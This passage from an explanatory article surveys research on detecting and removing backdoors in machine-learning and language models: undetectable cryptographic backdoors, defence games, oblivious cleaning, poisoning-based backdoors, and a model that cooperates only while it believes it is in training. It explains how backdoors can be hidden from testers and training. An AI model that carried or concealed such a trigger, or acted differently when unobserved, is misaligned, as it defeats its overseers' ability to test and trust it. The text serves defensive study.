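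Comparing internal signals with those of a clean model would have the same difficulty, because the block outputs exactly zero on inputs that nearly match the trigger. Backdoors in trained language models are often less exact. Prompts related to the trigger change the model's internal signals, and words other than the trigger can set off the behaviour, so these methods may find signs of the backdoor without the exact trigger.

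Weight-difference analysis could detect the toy block before anyone used the trigger, if fine-tuning had added the block. The block's aligned weights amplify a signal far more than random fine-tuning changes of the same size would, so the block would stand out as the strongest direction of change. This would not reveal what the direction does, but the first triggered input would produce an unusually strong signal along it. If the block was already in the original model, for instance because of poisoned pretraining text, subtracting the original model's weights would remove it entirely from the comparison.

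## Is there a limit to what any test can find?

There is a limit when someone designs a network to hide a backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can't be found by any efficient test, including tests that nobody has invented yet. But the proofs cover only particular kinds of network and tester, and none of them shows that ordinary training would produce such a backdoor.

A test is efficient, in this sense, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem (polynomial time). Trying every input is not efficient, because the time needed doubles with each extra input bit. The proofs also assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. These hardness assumptions are unproven, but researchers rely on them because long efforts to solve the problems have failed.

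### Testers who can only query the model

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester without the key can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

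If the bank can submit inputs and read the answers but can't see the weights, the company can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier, however it was trained, as long as one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The backdoor checks each input for a digital signature, which only someone with the key can produce, and a valid signature overrides the classifier's normal answer.

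No efficient tester, even one that can see the weights, can find a single input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. Every efficient method of recovering a trigger would therefore fail here. By contrast, anyone who reads the weights and bias of the earlier toy neuron can work out that all 20 bits must be on.

However, a tester who sees the weights may be able to spot the signature check, because the construction does not disguise it. The check has to run on every input, so its neurons can always be active, but it always outputs "invalid" on clean inputs. Ablating the whole check would therefore change nothing on clean inputs, and an average-case test would put it in the residue. Removing that residue would remove the backdoor, even though nobody could have found a trigger.

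Further training might not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer and a similar size, so that gradient descent on any loss leaves it unchanged. The rewritten network is redundant enough that changing any single weight doesn't affect its output, so every gradient is zero. Weight decay could in principle still change such a network, because it shrinks weights whatever their gradient.

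### Testers who can see the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a limit on testing for two simple kinds of network when the tester sees all the weights and the training data. Both have a single hidden layer with random weights that training never adjusts.

| What the tester sees | Models covered | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|
| answers to queries | any classifier | one-way functions exist |
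| weights and training data | one hidden layer of random cosine neurons | finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices is hard |
| weights and training data | one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | sparse principal component analysis is hard |

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problem assumed to be hard is finding a short step from one grid point to another. Sparse principal component analysis is the problem of finding a few variables that together account for an unusual amount of variation in noisy data. Its hardness follows from that of the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of points in a random network that are all connected to each other.

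In both constructions, the trainer follows the normal algorithm on the normal data but draws the supposedly random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. If the assumption holds, no efficient test can tell these weights from truly random ones.

In the cosine network, adding the key to an input flips the sign of every hidden neuron's output, which reverses the classification. The backdoor therefore uses the same neurons as ordinary inputs. It has no separate part that pruning could delete, so a researcher who kept every important weight would also keep the backdoor.

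Anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can get such a backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other. Developers train every layer of most networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors could survive that.

### Judging one input at a time

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

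1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function *f* from some class of functions.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either *f* and a random input, or *f\** and the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and must decide which pair it is.

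The class is defendable if some method wins with high probability against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time.

The random draw in step 2 is essential. Suppose each function in the class answers 1 on one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose a "normal" function that answers 1 on the trigger and a "backdoored" one that answers 1 on some other random input. In both cases the defender would almost always see a random-looking function that answers 0 on a random-looking input, and could do no better than guess.

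If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and on the class's VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is, and it also determines how many examples are needed to learn a function from the class. Up to a constant factor, and until guessing becomes the better option,

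chance that the defender loses ≈ VC dimension × ε

Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. The defender labels about 200,000 random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer for the input in question. A sample of that size has at most a 20% chance of including an input that the backdoor affects. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples and takes the majority prediction. If it differs from the suspect function's answer, the input is probably the trigger. This method fails at most about 0.15% of the time.

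Rarity hides a backdoor from an average-case test, but here it helps the defender, who can collect more clean examples before encountering a changed answer. But a flexible class cancels this advantage. If its VC dimension were a billion, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion, and the VC dimension of neural networks tends to grow with the number of weights.

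The general method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the class can be learned efficiently. The reverse doesn't always hold, and defence can be much faster than learning. One example is a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input bits. If a tree has 1,000 end points, at most about one random input in 1,000 takes a path of 20 or more questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long path, so the defender can flag any input that takes one.

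If one-way functions exist and programs can be obfuscated, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing across the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Obfuscating programs means rewriting them so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically. Neural networks can implement these circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient method can protect every network, even if the defender has all the weights and can see the triggered input.

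### A backdoor with no quiet parts

A backdoor in a decision tree can be detected because it sits on a path that few inputs take. Looking for unusual activity does not work on every program, however. Christiano and colleagues describe a backdoored formula, found by Thomas Read, in which every part is active on many ordinary inputs.

Take 21 random bits and a normal formula that outputs 1 when bits 20 and 21 are both on. The backdoored formula reads the first 20 bits in order and updates a running value at each step:

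- If bit 21 is on, the running value becomes the current bit. It ends up equal to bit 20, so the output is the same as the normal formula's.
- If bit 21 is off, the running value stays at 1 only as long as every bit so far has been on. The output is 1 if all 20 bits are on, where the normal formula would output 0.

The two formulas give different outputs on one input in 2²¹, or about one in two million. Yet every logic gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time. The gates do ordinary work half the time and check for the trigger the other half.

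The toy neuron also checks whether 20 bits are on, but it outputs zero for every other input. Ablating a typical gate in Read's formula, by contrast, would disrupt ordinary answers, so the backdoor would stay out of the residue. So would the backdoors that Liu and colleagues trained to share neurons with ordinary behaviour.

Rewriting the formula as an equivalent one with two parts can expose the backdoor. One part computes the normal rule, and the other is 1 only when the first 20 bits are all on, which happens about once in a million inputs. Whether a computation looks rarely active can therefore depend on how someone divides it into parts. Nobody has shown that parameter decomposition would separate a backdoor like this one.

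### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods that remove backdoors without detecting them, and compares this to washing germs off your hands without seeing them.

The idea comes from correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo *n* gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, you choose a random number *u*, have the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then have it add the results. A wrong answer for *x* + *y* itself no longer matters, because the program is almost never given that pair. Repeating this with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

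The same approach works for a machine-learning model if the correct answers have enough structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for three classes of function:

| Correct answers are close to | What the defender gets | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| a Fourier-heavy function of bits | a complete clean model | some correctly labelled data |
| a linear function | a clean answer for one input | a very accurate suspect model |
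| a polynomial | a clean answer for one input | an even more accurate suspect model |

Any function of bits can be written as a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends only on whether an odd or even number of certain bits are on. A function is Fourier-heavy if none of its nonzero weights is too small. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits. The defender queries the suspect model to find the parities with large weights, then estimates their weights again from correctly labelled data. Because the suspect model is accurate on average, the parities in the correct function also have large weights in the model, so the defender can find them. The new weights don't depend on the suspect model.

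For a linear function, the defender queries the suspect model at two random points on a line through the input and extrapolates to get the output for that input. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. An attacker can corrupt the answer for any particular input, but can't predict which points the defender will query.

Extrapolation magnifies small errors. With 1,000 variables, the suspect model must be about 20,000 times more accurate on most inputs than the defender wants the answer to be. For a degree-3 polynomial with the same number of variables, the factor is in the hundreds of billions, ignoring constants, so the polynomial result is far from practical.

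These guarantees hold however the attacker built the model, provided it is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest sample. They would therefore work even against an undetectable backdoor if the correct answers belong to one of the three classes and the inputs are uniformly distributed. Nobody has shown that photographs or ordinary text come close to meeting these conditions. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work in practice.

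Like pruning, cleaning a model this way can remove correct exceptions. If the right answers follow a linear rule except on a few rare inputs, the cleaned model will follow the rule on those inputs too.

### Do the limits apply to ordinary training?

The impossibility proofs apply only when someone builds in a signature check, tampers with the random numbers or obfuscates a program. They don't cover a network trained with ordinary regularisation when nobody plans to hide anything. A developer who generates the random starting weights independently also rules out the attack on random hidden layers.

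Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to reverse-engineer trained networks. They also point out that a developer has the training data and a record of the whole training process, which might be enough to find the trigger. In their own construction, anyone with the original secret key could detect it easily.

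An intermediate case is an attacker who poisons the training data but doesn't control the training itself. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such an attacker can't get cryptographic protection if the rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels of the examples. The backdoor works only if training on those examples teaches the network the rule, so the attacker can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule.

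Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. In one, the key was a single position in the input, and the attacker's success rose along with the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule. In the other, the key was fully random, which made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem. Neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance on this second rule.

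This is encouraging for a residue that comes from ordinary training, because any rare response it contains also had to be learnable. But the proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which may be very hard to get in practice. A developer who kept the training data may already have the examples but would still have to identify them, which could mean finding the 250 documents out of millions that taught the model a backdoor. The proof also doesn't cover a response that the training data never taught directly.

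The reassuring results in Christiano and colleagues' paper don't fully carry over to ordinary training either, because they assume a random trigger. The paper's main concern is a model that cooperates when its input suggests it is still in training, and stops cooperating otherwise. The architecture and training data determine this model's trigger, so if the defender trains new copies to vote on a suspicious answer, the copies might learn the same response and vote for it. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defences that examine how a network reaches its answer, as the decision-tree check does, but they have few examples.

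For an ordinary residue, then, nobody has proved that detection is impossible, and nobody has a method that guarantees it.

### Have recent AI results weakened the assumptions?

AI systems found major results in complexity theory and cryptography between October and December 2026, but the published ones don't disprove the assumptions used here. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, doesn't need exponential time. But a one-way function only has to take more than polynomial time to reverse, so one-way functions may still exist.

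On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems on certain structured lattices. The proof for cosine networks uses arbitrary lattices, which need not have that structure. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that Anthropic found no new attack on unstructured lattices. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the company said its other three papers had raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

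On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not publish their methods. Digital signatures can be built from any one-way function, so breaking particular schemes would not overturn the result for testers who can only query a model. The effect on obfuscation, which relies on several other assumptions, is harder to judge until the details are public. In these announcements, neither company mentioned planted clique or sparse principal component analysis, the basis of the ReLU result.

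If one of the assumptions failed, defenders would benefit, because the impossibility proof that depends on it would no longer hold. The guarantees for removing backdoors and the link between defence and VC dimension don't depend on any hardness assumption.
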